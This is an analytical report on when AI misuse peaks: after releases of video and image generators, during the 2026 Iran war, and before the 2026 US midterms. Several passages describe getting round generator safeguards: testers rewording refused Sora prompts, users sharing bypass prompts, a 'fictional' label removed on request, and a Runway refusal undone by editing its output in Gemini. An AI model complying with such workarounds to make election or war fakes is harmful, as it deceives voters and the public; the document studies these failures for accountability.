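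Misuse can also seem to begin later than it did because researchers take time to discover it. In September 2025, security researchers first found MalTerminal, a program that uses ChatGPT to write ransomware. But it connects to a version of OpenAI's service that was obsolete by November 2023, so someone probably built it within a year of ChatGPT's release, almost two years before anyone reported it.

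The arguments for fast and slow adoption may each be right about different people. Someone who wants a shocking picture can discard nine bad results and post the tenth, but someone who runs malware or a fraud scheme needs a new model to work repeatedly, and already has methods that do. If so, the misuse in the first week after a release should consist mainly of pranks, hoaxes and sexual images, with fraud and hacking growing later and more gradually.

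### Video generators

OpenAI released Sora 2 as a free iPhone app, and people downloaded it a million times in five days. The app's public feed consisted entirely of AI-generated clips about ten seconds long. Michigan Public's *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025) found a fascist SpongeBob, a dog driving a car and Jesus playing Minecraft there in the first week. Much of this was tasteless or silly rather than harmful, so the total number of clips is a poor measure of misuse.

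Some clips did deceive people. In *OpenAI's Sora*, a report for the company NewsGuard, which tracks false claims online, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) identified three Sora videos that had gone viral as supposed evidence that police had detained and pepper-sprayed left-wing protesters in early October. The videos drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok, although all three still carried the Sora watermark. Anyone could remove the watermark with a free online tool in about four minutes.

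On 14 October, Rubinson and Chomnalez tested how readily the app would make such videos. They took the 20 most recent false claims in NewsGuard's database, leaving out six about named officials because Sora's rules already covered public figures. When the app refused, they reworded the request up to twice. Sora produced a video for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them on the first attempt. With so few claims, the true rate for claims of this kind could plausibly be from about 60 to 90 per cent. The result shows that a determined user could usually get a false news clip. The test did not measure how many users tried, but RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025) reports that users were sharing prompts to get round the app's restrictions on sexual and other content.

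OpenAI had barred videos of public figures who had not agreed to appear, but users could still depict some who had died. Some users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that the company called disrespectful. OpenAI paused all depictions of him after his daughter Bernice King complained, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*. CP24's *OpenAI’s Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes after his family complained* (2025) dates the announcement to a Thursday, which was 16 October. OpenAI also let the estates of other historical figures ask it to block their likenesses, as Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* reports, so families had to find out about the problem and object before they got any protection.

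Interest in the app faded quickly. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that daily users peaked at about a million shortly after launch and soon fell to less than half that. Downloads held up longer, peaking at more than three million in November and falling to about 1.1 million in February, according to figures in International Business Times UK. Many people evidently tried the app and left. In March 2026, AP (2026) reported that OpenAI was closing it. If misuse rose and fell with the number of users, it also peaked in the first weeks. But the people who stayed may have been more or less inclined to misuse the app than those who left, which the usage figures don't measure.

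Google released Veo 3 in May 2025. About two weeks later, journalists at Time magazine used it to make realistic videos of a crowd burning a Hindu temple and an election worker shredding ballots. This test showed what the model would produce for a journalist, which is different from evidence that the public was misusing it. Evidence of public misuse came in early July, when Media Matters, an American media watchdog, described racist TikTok videos that carried the Veo watermark, some with millions of views. This evidence is again a set of examples, and the videos may have begun to spread well before Media Matters reported on them.

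### GPT Image 2 and its successor

Unlike most releases, ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a public daily count of its output. Zewde and colleagues searched X for posts that credited the model and found 572 confirmed images on the day of its release, 21 April 2026, and 1,175 the next day. The count then fell every day, to 911, 723, 597 and finally 204 on 26 April. The last drop may be exaggerated if collection stopped before the day ended.

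One would expect this pattern from curiosity, but it reveals almost nothing about misuse. The daily figures add up to 4,182, close to the 4,187 images whose posts openly named the model, so they appear to cover only those images. People who pass off a fake as real don't name the model, so the count leaves out most of the images that matter here. X also strips the hidden data that identifies an image as AI-made, so outsiders can't easily find the undeclared ones. The count does show that people were most eager to display the model's abilities in its first three days, when others could most easily get ideas from their posts.

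Some of the earliest alarming examples were demonstrations of this kind. LiveMint describes a user on X who posted a realistic cheque for 69,000 rupees made out to himself, with a caption saying it was worrying. Nobody seems to have tried to cash it, and LiveMint had not verified his account. Znews' *Từ hôm nay, đừng tin ảnh chụp màn hình* describes cases closer to real misuse. A fake screenshot announcing the closure of the games company Xishanju spread through dozens of Chinese chat groups, and the electronics company Xiaomi had to deny a series of fake images, including one of Apple's Tim Cook signing a partnership with it. These are anecdotes, and it's unclear whether the people who made the fakes meant to do harm.

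A more serious claim is that an influence operation used the model within days. StreamingMeme's *GPT Image 2 faces first documented disinformation misuse* (2026) reported this on 26 April, but StreamingMeme is a news aggregator that took the story from the website StartupFortune, which credited researchers. The claim is therefore third-hand and shouldn't be treated as established without the researchers' own report. That report would have to explain how they identified the model, since X removes the hidden data, and say whether the operation was new or had only switched tools.

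The next version, ChatGPT Images 2.5, came out on 8 September. NewsGuard asked it for incriminating pictures of 20 candidates in the US midterm elections and got 16, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT fabricó imágenes falsas de candidatos al Congreso de Estados Unidos* (2026). One showed a Senate candidate at a party with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, whom she is not known to have met. A Brennan Center for Justice study published a day earlier was more reassuring, because the standard version of ChatGPT answered requests for photos of election fraud with cartoons. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election deepfakes* (2026) reports the same result for a picture of ballot stuffing. The tests differ mainly in that NewsGuard asked for named people, while the other two asked for scenes of election interference, which OpenAI had built its cartoon safeguard to handle.

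Infobae published NewsGuard's result more than six weeks after the release, and the success rate was 80 per cent, the same as Sora 2's two weeks after its own release. In December, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reported that the generator would also readily make fake front pages of real newspapers. If a model is as easy to misuse in its second month as in its first, weak safeguards can't explain a peak in the first week, which would have to come from users' curiosity or from other events. A German case fits the second explanation, because an attack on a Pride event in Berlin, not a new model, determined when the fake appeared. Watson's *KI-Test* (2026) describes a fake post in the style of the news programme Tagesschau, apparently made with ChatGPT, which blamed Russia for the attack.

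Safeguards also vary between companies. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will happily create fake news articles* reports that in tests by the German newsroom CORRECTIV, ChatGPT made most of the fake news items requested, whereas Meta AI made only one fake media post. People who want to make fakes can use whichever tool refuses least, so a new model with strict safeguards may have little effect on the total number of fakes. A permissive one may mostly attract people who were already making them.

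### Models that nobody can withdraw

OpenAI could close Sora, and X could restrict Grok. The developer of an open-weight model can't do either, because it publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computer. The image generators Stable Diffusion and Flux are open-weight models. Users can also train them further on pictures of a particular person and share the resulting variant.

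Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted nearly 35,000 downloadable image generator variants designed to imitate identifiable people, according to *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, a press release from the Oxford Internet Institute. Of these, 96 per cent depicted women, and many carried tags such as "porn" or "nude". A user could make one on a home computer in 15 minutes with as few as 20 pictures of the victim. Most were on Civitai, a popular site for sharing models. People had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 500,000 downloads a month over two and a half years, or roughly 430 for each variant.

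These totals suggest a slow accumulation. Someone has to make each variant, because it depicts a specific person, and it then stays available for others to download. But a cumulative total can only rise, and an average of 500,000 a month could hide large bursts after the release of a better model. Comparing monthly counts of new variants with the release dates of Stable Diffusion and Flux would show whether such bursts occurred. The number of images is also unknown, since each downloaded variant can produce as many as its user wants.

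In May 2025 Civitai promised to remove all deepfakes of identifiable people, which would take all 35,000 variants off the site. Removal would make them harder for newcomers to find, but it wouldn't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

### What threat reports reveal about speed

OpenAI's 2026 reports on the abusers it has caught describe patient operations. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to write social media posts for a covert campaign against new data centres in the United States. In August, OpenAI described a Russian operation, built around a supposed think tank, that used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the think tank's articles. ChatGPT could already write social media posts in 2022, so operations like these don't need the latest model.

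Another report in October, summarised in 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, describes an Iranian operation that invented at least seven journalists and placed close to 100 articles, counting reprints, in about a dozen outlets. It also describes a Russian operation that ran a front organisation in Latin America. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, this group spread a fake recording about an imminent state of emergency and a water cut-off in La Paz. Setting up a fake institution takes a long time, and the group seems to have timed its fakes to political events rather than to releases of new models.

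Such reports are only weak evidence that abusers adopt new models slowly. They show when a company caught an operation, which may be long after the operation first tried a model. A company also sees only its own service clearly. OpenAI (2025) found that one Russian operation had turned to other companies' tools to make videos, but could not confirm which models the operation had used. An operation that moves to each new video generator as it appears could therefore go unnoticed by every company whose tools it has stopped using.

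### Price, ease, reach and a public feed

The releases differ in what they cost, how much skill they require and where other people see the results.

| Release | Price and access | Where others see the output | Best evidence on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok editing on X | Free until January 2026 | Public replies under the original photo | Counts from before and during the surge |
| Sora 2 | Free by invitation, about five clips a day | The app's own feed | Test and viral fakes |
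| Veo 3 | Paid subscription at first | Wherever users post it | Test and viral clips |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | Free to all ChatGPT users | Wherever users post it | Individual fakes |
| Open-weight image models | Free, but need a suitable computer and some skill | Wherever users post it | Cumulative total |

A low price and ease of use seem necessary for a wave of misuse but not sufficient. ChatGPT Images 2.0 was free, easy to use and available to a huge number of people, but the early evidence of misuse is only scattered fakes. Open-weight models are also free, but they take more work to use, which may have spread their misuse over years.

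Limits on how much each person can make probably matter less than they appear to. Sora 2 had about a million daily users at its peak. With five free clips each, they could have made up to five million clips a day, about ten times the number of images the Grok account posted daily during its surge. Sora's rule against depicting living public figures without their agreement was probably a more important restriction, since Grok would alter a stranger's photo on request.

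The public feed is the most plausible explanation for the speed of the Grok wave. It showed users what was possible, gave them an audience and, on X, put the result in front of the victim. Sora's feed did the first two, and abuse appeared there within weeks too. But the five releases differ in too many ways to prove that the feed was responsible. A private tool could also have had an equally sharp wave in its first week without anyone outside the company noticing. OpenAI and Google could test this by publishing daily counts of the abusive requests they detect, refused or not, for the weeks before and after each launch.

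## Do wars set off waves of AI misuse?

False pictures and videos have long circulated in wartime, and people now make many of them with AI. The best evidence comes from the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, with the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 as a comparison. In March 2026, European fact-checkers devoted 39 per cent of their articles to the new war, and they published 60 per cent more articles about AI-made content than in February. This is strong evidence of a wave of fakes about the war, but it is less clear that the war raised total AI misuse, because AI-made content had taken up just as large a share of fact-checks in January, before the war began.

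### What European fact-checkers counted

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network, surveys its member fact-checkers every month. It counts how many articles they published, how many covered each topic, and how many dealt with content made or altered with AI.

EDMO's *La désinformation utilise les JO d'hiver pour diffuser des fausses nouvelles anti-ukrainiennes* (2026) reports 1,253 articles for February 2026, 211 of them about AI-made content. EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) reports 1,690 articles for March, including 665 about the war and 338 about AI-made content on any topic.

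| Month | Organisations | Fact-checks | About war with Iran | About AI-made content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 31 | 1,502 | 212 (14%) | 147 (10%) |
| February 2026 | 32 | 1,253 | None listed | 211 (17%) |
| March 2026 | 34 | 1,690 | 665 (39%) | 338 (20%) |
| April 2026 | 34 | 1,644 | 174 (11%) | 236 (14%) |
| June 2026 | 32 | 1,361 | 18 (1%) | 210 (15%) |

Some of the rise from 211 to 338 has nothing to do with the war, because two more organisations answered the questionnaire in March and March has three more days. Per organisation and per day, the rise is about 36 per cent instead of 60. Seven organisations, including the German and Spanish news agencies dpa and EFE, answered for March but not February. Five answered only for February, and two of those specialise in medical claims. A group with more newsrooms and fewer medical specialists would probably report more war fakes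 even if the same material were circulating.

The war also displaced other work. Articles on all other topics fell from 1,253 to 1,025, although more organisations were reporting. EDMO doesn't say how many of the 338 AI items concerned the war. If AI-made content made up 17 per cent of the articles on other topics, as in February, it accounted for about 173 of them. The remaining 165 or so would then be about the war, or a quarter of all the war articles. On that assumption, AI items on other subjects fell by 38, perhaps only because fact-checkers had less time to look for them.

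AI's share of the total had been climbing for months before the war. It was about 14 per cent in November 2025 and a record 16 per cent in December (252 of 1,605 items; EDMO, 2026). It reached 20 per cent in January, a month that EDMO's *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland and Iran fuel disinformation in Europe* (2026) describes as full of other emergencies. The share in March equalled January's record and was three percentage points higher than February's, so the size of any wartime increase depends on which month is used as the baseline.

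In April the war's share of fact-checks dropped from 39 to 11 per cent, and AI's share dropped from 20 to 14. EDMO's *Orbán's fall sends shockwaves in disinformation's European ecosystem* (2026) suggests that AI-made content declined because April had fewer crises and big events than the previous three months, and because OpenAI was closing Sora. The closure makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to the war's loss of prominence. By June the war had almost vanished from the fact-checks, but AI's share was back up to 15 per cent after another drop in May. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) attributes this mainly to a craze for AI-made clips of football fans, many of them sexualised. AI fakes seem to follow public attention, and a war is one of several events that can attract it.

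### Why fact-checks understate a flood

EDMO's members seem to have been working near their limit. They published about 1.6 articles per organisation per day in March 2026. They published at the same rate in April, when the war took up far less of their time, and in June 2025, during the earlier war. If they could not publish many more, their total output is not enough to tell whether fakes doubled or rose tenfold.

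A fact-checking article also usually deals with one claim, however many people post it. If 5,000 accounts share the same fake missile strike, EDMO may count it once, or several times if fact-checkers in different countries each write about it.

Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch said in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* that the volume of fakes had also slowed his team's investigations of possible war crimes, though it had not changed how they investigate. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS said her team had received an unprecedented number of requests to check content for signs of AI. After a strike killed more than a hundred girls at a school in the Iranian town of Minab, opponents of the Iranian government dismissed real images of the victims as AI-made, and investigators had to establish that they were authentic. The chatbot Grok's answers to users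 misidentified real footage from Minab as showing an attack in Pakistan or Afghanistan.

### Other counts of the same war

New York Times reporters identified more than 110 different AI-made images and videos about the war in its first two weeks, according to Art of the Prank's *You Say You Want a Revolution*, which reprints the opening of their 13 March article. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral* adds that the fakes reached a combined audience of millions. The reporters counted each fake once and looked for examples by hand, so their figure isn't directly comparable to the four million Grok images. It is a minimum for the number of fakes, and without a matching count for the two weeks before the war, it can't show how much that number increased.

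Shayan Sardarizadeh, a journalist on the BBC's verification team, had followed earlier conflicts. On 4 March, the fifth day of this war, he wrote that it might already have set the record for viral AI-made videos and images, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*.

An analysis of Community Notes on X by Brookings, an American think tank, uses a longer baseline. Community Notes are short corrections written by users, which appear under a post if enough raters who usually disagree find them helpful. X makes every note public, including those it never displays under a post. The analysis found that users had written more than 5,000 notes mentioning AI since the start of the war, the highest rate since generative AI tools became widely available.

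The notes are also imperfect evidence, because the search terms included words such as "bot", which people also use for automated accounts, and a note that calls a video AI-made may be wrong. The baseline was rising too, from 1.5 per cent of notes mentioning AI around the 2024 US election to 7 to 8 per cent in the two months before the analysis. Notes about AI had also surged in those two months, after a terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia and violence involving immigration officers in Minnesota. Both the EDMO figures and the notes therefore indicate that the number of suspected AI fakes rose during the war, while AI's share of all disputed content stayed close to the high level of the preceding months.

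### The twelve-day war as a comparison

The June 2025 war was shorter and produced fewer fact-checks per day. EDMO's *Israel-Iran war* (2025) counted 212 articles about it, or about 12 a day from the first strikes on 13 June to the end of the month, compared with 21 a day in March 2026. AI-made content accounted for 10 per cent of all fact-checks that June, then a record. The share was twice as high during the second war, but it had already reached that level in January, so the second war can't explain the doubling.

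EDMO wasn't sure why AI played such a large part in June 2025 but suggested two likely causes: realistic AI video had become cheap and easy to make, and real footage was scarce, partly because Israel had asked people not to share pictures of the places Iran had hit. Google had released Veo 3 only weeks earlier. Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking organisation based in Canada, thought Veo was the most likely source of a fake video of Israelis protesting for peace. Because the war gave people a motive to misuse AI just after a better tool came out, the war's effect can't be separated from the effect of the release.

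Factnameh's *The First AI War* gives some support to the scarcity explanation. When Israel bombed Tehran on 13 June, Factnameh's staff expected the usual old photos with false captions but found none, because residents were posting so much real footage. The AI fakes appeared after Iran fired missiles back, and many showed imaginary damage in Israel. This pattern would be expected if fakes fill gaps left by missing footage, but the Iranian government's strong motive to exaggerate its retaliation would also produce it.

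Real images were scarce in 2026 as well. Planet Labs, which runs a large fleet of imaging satellites, lengthened its delay on detailed pictures of the region from four days to two weeks, leaving less material for checking claims about bombed bases. The state-controlled Tehran Times published a supposed satellite image of a destroyed American radar in Qatar that was actually a Google Earth picture altered with AI.

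Factnameh also traced some of the 2025 fakes to people who may not have meant to deceive anyone. The Tehran Times took a video captioned "Doomsday in Tel Aviv" from a TikTok account that regularly makes fantasy scenes of destruction. An image of a crater that people shared as proof of an Iranian strike came from an art account and predated the war. In such cases the deception began when somebody presented the image or video as news, and that person may never have used AI. Counting AI-made war fakes therefore doesn't measure how many people misused AI in response to the war.

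AI may also have replaced older methods of deception. EDMO notes that false stories about wars used to rely mostly on real images taken out of context. Brookings describes AI-made content as a small fraction of the misleading material early in the war between Israel and Hamas in 2023, and recycled clips remained common in 2026. Someone who would once have reposted old footage of an explosion in Syria may now generate a fake one with AI, which increases AI misuse but not necessarily deception.

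### Who made the fakes

State-linked accounts, partisans on both sides and people seeking advertising revenue all spread AI-made material about the 2026 war. Cesarini, who chairs EDMO's board, identifies the same mixture in *Flooding Reality*. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much came from each group.

Iranian officials and state media posted fake images at once. Tuquero (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that the Iranian embassy in Austria posted an AI-made picture of a child's bloodstained backpack on 28 February in connection with the Minab strike. The Tehran Times published its fake satellite image the same day. The backpack picture illustrated real deaths, and Alimardani pointed out that exposing it as fake helped people who wanted to deny that the bombing had happened.

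Researchers at Clemson University found about 60 covert accounts linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The operators posed as Latina women in Texas and people in the British Isles, among others. Before the war they posted about immigration and Scottish independence, and after the strikes they switched to supporting the Iranian government. This is displacement, because the operators were already running a deceptive campaign and the war only changed its topic. Tuquero doesn't report whether the operators used AI. In March, Meta said it had seen no new covert campaigns connected with the war on its services, though such campaigns usually take time to set up.

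Partisans also made or shared fakes that favoured Israel and the United States. EDMO's examples include AI images of Iranian officials disguised in women's clothing, while the other side circulated a picture of an Israeli battalion surrendering to the Lebanese group Hezbollah. As early as 4 March, *'Narrative war'* (Chopra, 2026) described supporters of both sides flooding social media with falsehoods. It is often impossible to tell a sincere supporter from a paid one. Alimardani said accounts using AI to spread the Iranian government's message could belong to either.

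Other people were probably motivated by money. Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, saw accounts in India and Pakistan spreading false claims about the war, and some of these accounts appeared to earn income from their posts. The war created an audience, and X pays subscribers according to how much attention their posts attract, so a spectacular fake can be profitable whichever side it favours.

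### Cyabra's claim of a central campaign

Cyabra, a company that sells analysis of online influence campaigns, argues that much of the pro-Iranian material came from one operation. In *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online*, it claims to have found a coordinated campaign that gained more than 145 million views in under two weeks, 72 per cent of them on TikTok. It classed 19 per cent of the accounts it analysed as inauthentic.

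Cyabra's figures don't add up to its headline figure of 145 million. Its first investigation covered 28 February to 7 March and found 18 million potential views. The second, which ran to 23 March, found another 40 million. That makes 58 million over more than three weeks. The headline figure may, for example, cover a broader set of accounts, but Cyabra doesn't explain the difference.

Cyabra's evidence for coordination is more persuasive than its total. Dozens of accounts posted videos of grieving American children with identical dialogue and staging. One account published seven videos, apparently from the same prompt, within a single minute on 15 March. On 5 March, Cyabra counted 1,053 posts at 07:00 UTC and another 1,191 at 11:00. Both bursts were more than five times the average rate in its first investigation, which covered about 37,000 posts over eight days, or fewer than 200 an hour.

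But people who copy a popular clip also end up posting identical videos, and many accounts may post at once after a piece of news. Cyabra's most successful example is an account that built a following with harmless AI-made clips, then turned to the war and gained 17 million views. Cyabra calls this a sleeper account, but someone chasing advertising money would have done the same. The findings make it likely that some accounts shared a source of videos, but they don't establish that the Iranian state ran all of them, or that the 81 per cent of accounts Cyabra did not class as inauthentic were following orders.

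### X cuts off the money

On 3 March, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a penalty for users who posted AI-made videos of an armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI. According to Social Media Today, X would suspend them from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days, and permanently if they did it again. X would find violations through Community Notes or hidden data that identifies a video as AI-made.

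Both methods miss a great deal. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, examined notes written by the evening before the announcement. They found 11 posts, with more than 36 million views, that had a visible note about misleading or undisclosed AI content on the war. Another 38 posts, with 47 million views, had notes that looked accurate but weren't displayed because too few people had rated them. If X had acted only on visible notes, it would have penalised fewer than a quarter of the 49 posts, and the rest had more than half the views. Hidden data is no more reliable, because AI tools add it inconsistently and users can remove it.

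All the accounts with visible notes in that sample were paying subscribers, which made them eligible to earn from their posts. The rule therefore targeted a real incentive, but only for some of the people involved, since an embassy or a committed partisan doesn't need the income. The rule didn't require X to remove anything, and it covered only AI-made videos, so users could still earn money from recycled footage and video game scenes.

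Observers saw little improvement over the next two weeks. Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, said the feeds he monitored were "still flooded" with AI-made war content, according to Arab News' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026). He pointed to a paying user's AI clip of an Iranian strike on Israel that had more views than Bier's announcement. Another subscriber ignored Bier's request to label a fake video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper on fire, and the post stayed up and passed two million views. X did not respond when asked how many accounts it had suspended from the programme. Without that number, or a count of fakes before and after 3 March, nobody can tell whether the rule failed or prevented even more fakes.

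### Hackers reacted within hours

The war also set off a burst of cyberattacks. The security companies that counted them have not shown that the attackers used AI, but the attacks do show how quickly scattered groups can respond to the same war.

Radware, a security company, recorded 149 claimed denial-of-service attacks from 28 February to 2 March, The Hacker News reports. These attacks flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Twelve groups claimed to have attacked 110 organisations in 16 countries. Two of the groups, Keymous+ and DieNet, were responsible for nearly 70 per cent of the activity, so the burst depended much more on them than on a large number of new attackers.

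Radware's three-day total doesn't show how far the attacks rose above their usual rate. Intel 471's *Israeli, US strikes against Iran triggers a surge in hacktivist activity* (2026) provides a partial check. Politically motivated hackers often post a link to a public website-testing service as proof that they have knocked a site offline, and Intel 471 counts those links. It found a significant increase on 28 February and a sustained level afterwards, but its published chart begins on 27 February, so readers can compare the surge with only one earlier day.

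Hacker groups began publicly taking sides within hours of the first strikes. The pro-Russian group NoName057(16) joined on 2 March, and other pro-Russian groups followed. Some groups worked together, and groups often repost one another's claims to gain followers, so those that joined later may have been responding to other hackers as much as to the war.

These were also claims, and hackers have reason to exaggerate. Sophos (2026), another security company, reported "a surge in hacktivist activity, but not an escalation in risk". Most of it was denial-of-service attacks, defaced websites and unverified claims of break-ins. Such groups have previously passed off old stolen data as new. Intel 471 judged that the actual damage was probably negligible.

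Iran's state hackers seemed mostly quiet at first. By 2 March, Sophos had not confirmed any specific campaign connected with the war, though Cotton Sandstorm, a state-linked group, revived an old online identity and claimed to have hacked websites in Bahrain. Iran had largely shut down its own internet, which may have hindered hackers inside the country, and a careful break-in can go unnoticed for months. Intel 471 expected most groups to lose interest over the following months, but expected the most committed and the state-linked attackers to carry on.

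## Do elections concentrate AI misuse around polling day?

Elections seem to prompt AI misuse over many months, with no clear peak in the final days. Before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, campaigns ran AI-made attack ads from at least January and spent more on them per day as the vote approached. Foreign influence campaigns did not surge around election day, although US intelligence agencies had been warning about them for months. The ad counts are fairly good evidence of timing, but many of the ads were lawful and some were too absurd to deceive anyone. The evidence on covert fakes is much weaker because nobody has published a count by date.

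### Why the last days could be the worst

Elections are scheduled, so anyone who wants to influence one can prepare. Every party has a motive to misuse AI in the same period, as does any foreign government with a preferred winner. The motive ends when the polls close, because a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe is of little use to her opponents after that.

A fake released just before the vote is also harder to correct. If fact-checkers need two days to expose a fake video, one released a week before the vote leaves them five days to spread the correction, while one released the evening before leaves them none. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, makes this point in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, and adds that the problem is greatest for falsehoods about how to vote.

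But a late fake has less time to spread, and by then many people have already voted. In 2026, Americans cast more than 61 million ballots before election day, according to NPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026). An advertiser who wants voters to see a message many times will start early, while someone with a single hoax has more reason to wait. An election could therefore bring months of AI-made ads followed by a short burst of hoaxes.

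### The 2024 forecasts

Many people expected AI to disrupt the 2024 elections. That January, the World Economic Forum's annual risk report ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because so many countries were about to vote. Fortune (2024) reported that late in the US campaign, intelligence officials debunked fake videos, some from Russia, that claimed to show election interference in Pennsylvania and Georgia. Fortune did not say whether the videos were made with AI.

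Later reviews found less than the forecasts had suggested. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI-made content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its services during that year's major elections. A classified US assessment found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the presidential election, but concluded that Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns (Matishak, 2026, *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*). Neither finding shows whether misuse clustered around polling day, because even an unsuccessful campaign can peak then.

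### AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

The best evidence with dates comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising in the United States. It looked for AI-made ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for synthetic scenes. The project published its first count in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and updated it in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October figures below come from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026), and the final figures come from CNA and UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US*.

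| Date of count | AI-made ads | Total spending | Ads with an AI disclaimer | Spending per day since previous count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7m | 48% | – |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80m | 31% | $0.6m |
| 11 October | 220 | $137m | 27% | $1.5m |
| Last weekend before the vote | Close to 300 | Over $187m | Less than half | $2.4m |

Daily spending in the last three weeks was about four times the summer rate, and new ads rose from about 1.3 a day to nearly four. Even so, advertisers had spent almost three-quarters of the final total by 11 October.

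Political advertising of every kind increases before an election, which explains some of the rise. Figures in Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) imply that US Senate ad spending grew from about $25 million a day in most of September to $33 million a day in the following fortnight. In late October it rose again in most of the top races but fell in Texas, Georgia and North Carolina. Without a late-October total for all races, we can't tell whether AI's share of advertising grew in the final weeks. Total campaign ad spending had passed $10 billion by late October, according to Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026), so AI-made ads accounted for less than 2 per cent of it.

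Better counting also explains some of the growth between May and September, because the project's staff had only just begun to examine ads themselves in May. The project found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 election, but it may have missed more, since it described its tracking of them as a new line of work in May 2026. Missed ads could hardly explain a rise of more than 3,700 times. The election itself can't explain it either, since both years had a polling day. Cheaper and better tools are a more likely reason. In IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026), one ad maker said that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate.

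Most of this wave came from one side of the contest, even though both parties shared a motive to use AI. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* reports that more than 90 per cent of the spending supported Republicans.

### Which of the ads were deceptive

Using AI in an ad isn't misuse in itself. In one ad described by KPBS, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, hides inside a Trojan horse with other left-wing politicians. The ad is hostile, but viewers would not mistake it for real footage.

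AI disclaimers are a poor guide to which ads were deceptive. IBTimes UK describes an ad in which El-Sayed laughs at a card reading "Celebrate 9/11", alongside a family photo that the news agency AFP said was fabricated. That ad carried a disclaimer. An ad showing Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia having beauty treatments to cover up his "ugly record" had no disclaimer, although the joke was fairly obvious.

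The hardest cases mix real and invented material. In Texas, Republican candidate Ken Paxton's campaign released a video in which his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, appears to rewrite the Book of Genesis. Dale Leal reports that the words came from things Talarico had said, but the scene was invented and the AI notice appeared only after 20 seconds. A video from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee went further. It showed a fake Talarico reading his real tweets and adding comments he had never made, and viewers could not tell the real words from the invented ones. In a survey cited by Greenwood, 95 per cent of respondents said it was unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said.

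The share of ads with a disclaimer fell from 48 to 27 per cent between May and October. Of the 56 ads added to the count between 4 September and 11 October, only about nine had one. Part of this fall may be due to the search method rather than growing concealment. Labelled ads are the easiest to find, so they probably made up too high a share of the first counts, and that share would fall as the staff got better at spotting the others. Many advertisers also had no duty to disclose. No general federal law requires a disclaimer, only about 30 states have rules on deepfakes in campaign ads, and some of those rules don't require one either.

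Nobody has sorted the nearly 300 ads into deceptive and harmless ones. The total therefore measures how quickly campaigns adopted AI, and only an unknown share of the ads are misuse.

### False claims and willing image generators

NewsGuard, whose tests of Sora and ChatGPT exposed weak safeguards, also tracked false claims about the midterms. By 26 October it had logged 432 appearances of 32 claims on 12 platforms, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). Fourteen of the claims alleged election fraud, and X accounted for 57 per cent of the appearances. Some of the claims may not have involved AI, and a single total doesn't indicate whether they appeared at a steady rate or increased shortly before polling day.

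People could make such fakes throughout the campaign. In the spring, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, tested six image generators, and all produced fake election material. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes images of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive and an official-looking federal memo that reported millions of ineligible voters.

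Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, reran the tests in October and found real improvement only at OpenAI. In the spring, ChatGPT had occasionally made realistic fakes, and its faster version had removed a "fictional" label from the fake memo on request. By October, the faster version drew the memo as a cartoon and the slower one refused to make it.

Two of the five generators had become more useful to forgers. Google's Gemini made more realistic images and no longer added a visible watermark, though it kept an invisible one. Meta AI made a fake executive order restricting mail voting, which it had refused to make in April, but garbled some of the text. The other three had changed little.

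Some partial refusals were easy to undo. When Ahmed and his colleagues asked the image generator Runway for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it showed ordinary mail instead. They then gave the picture to Gemini, which changed the mail to ballots.

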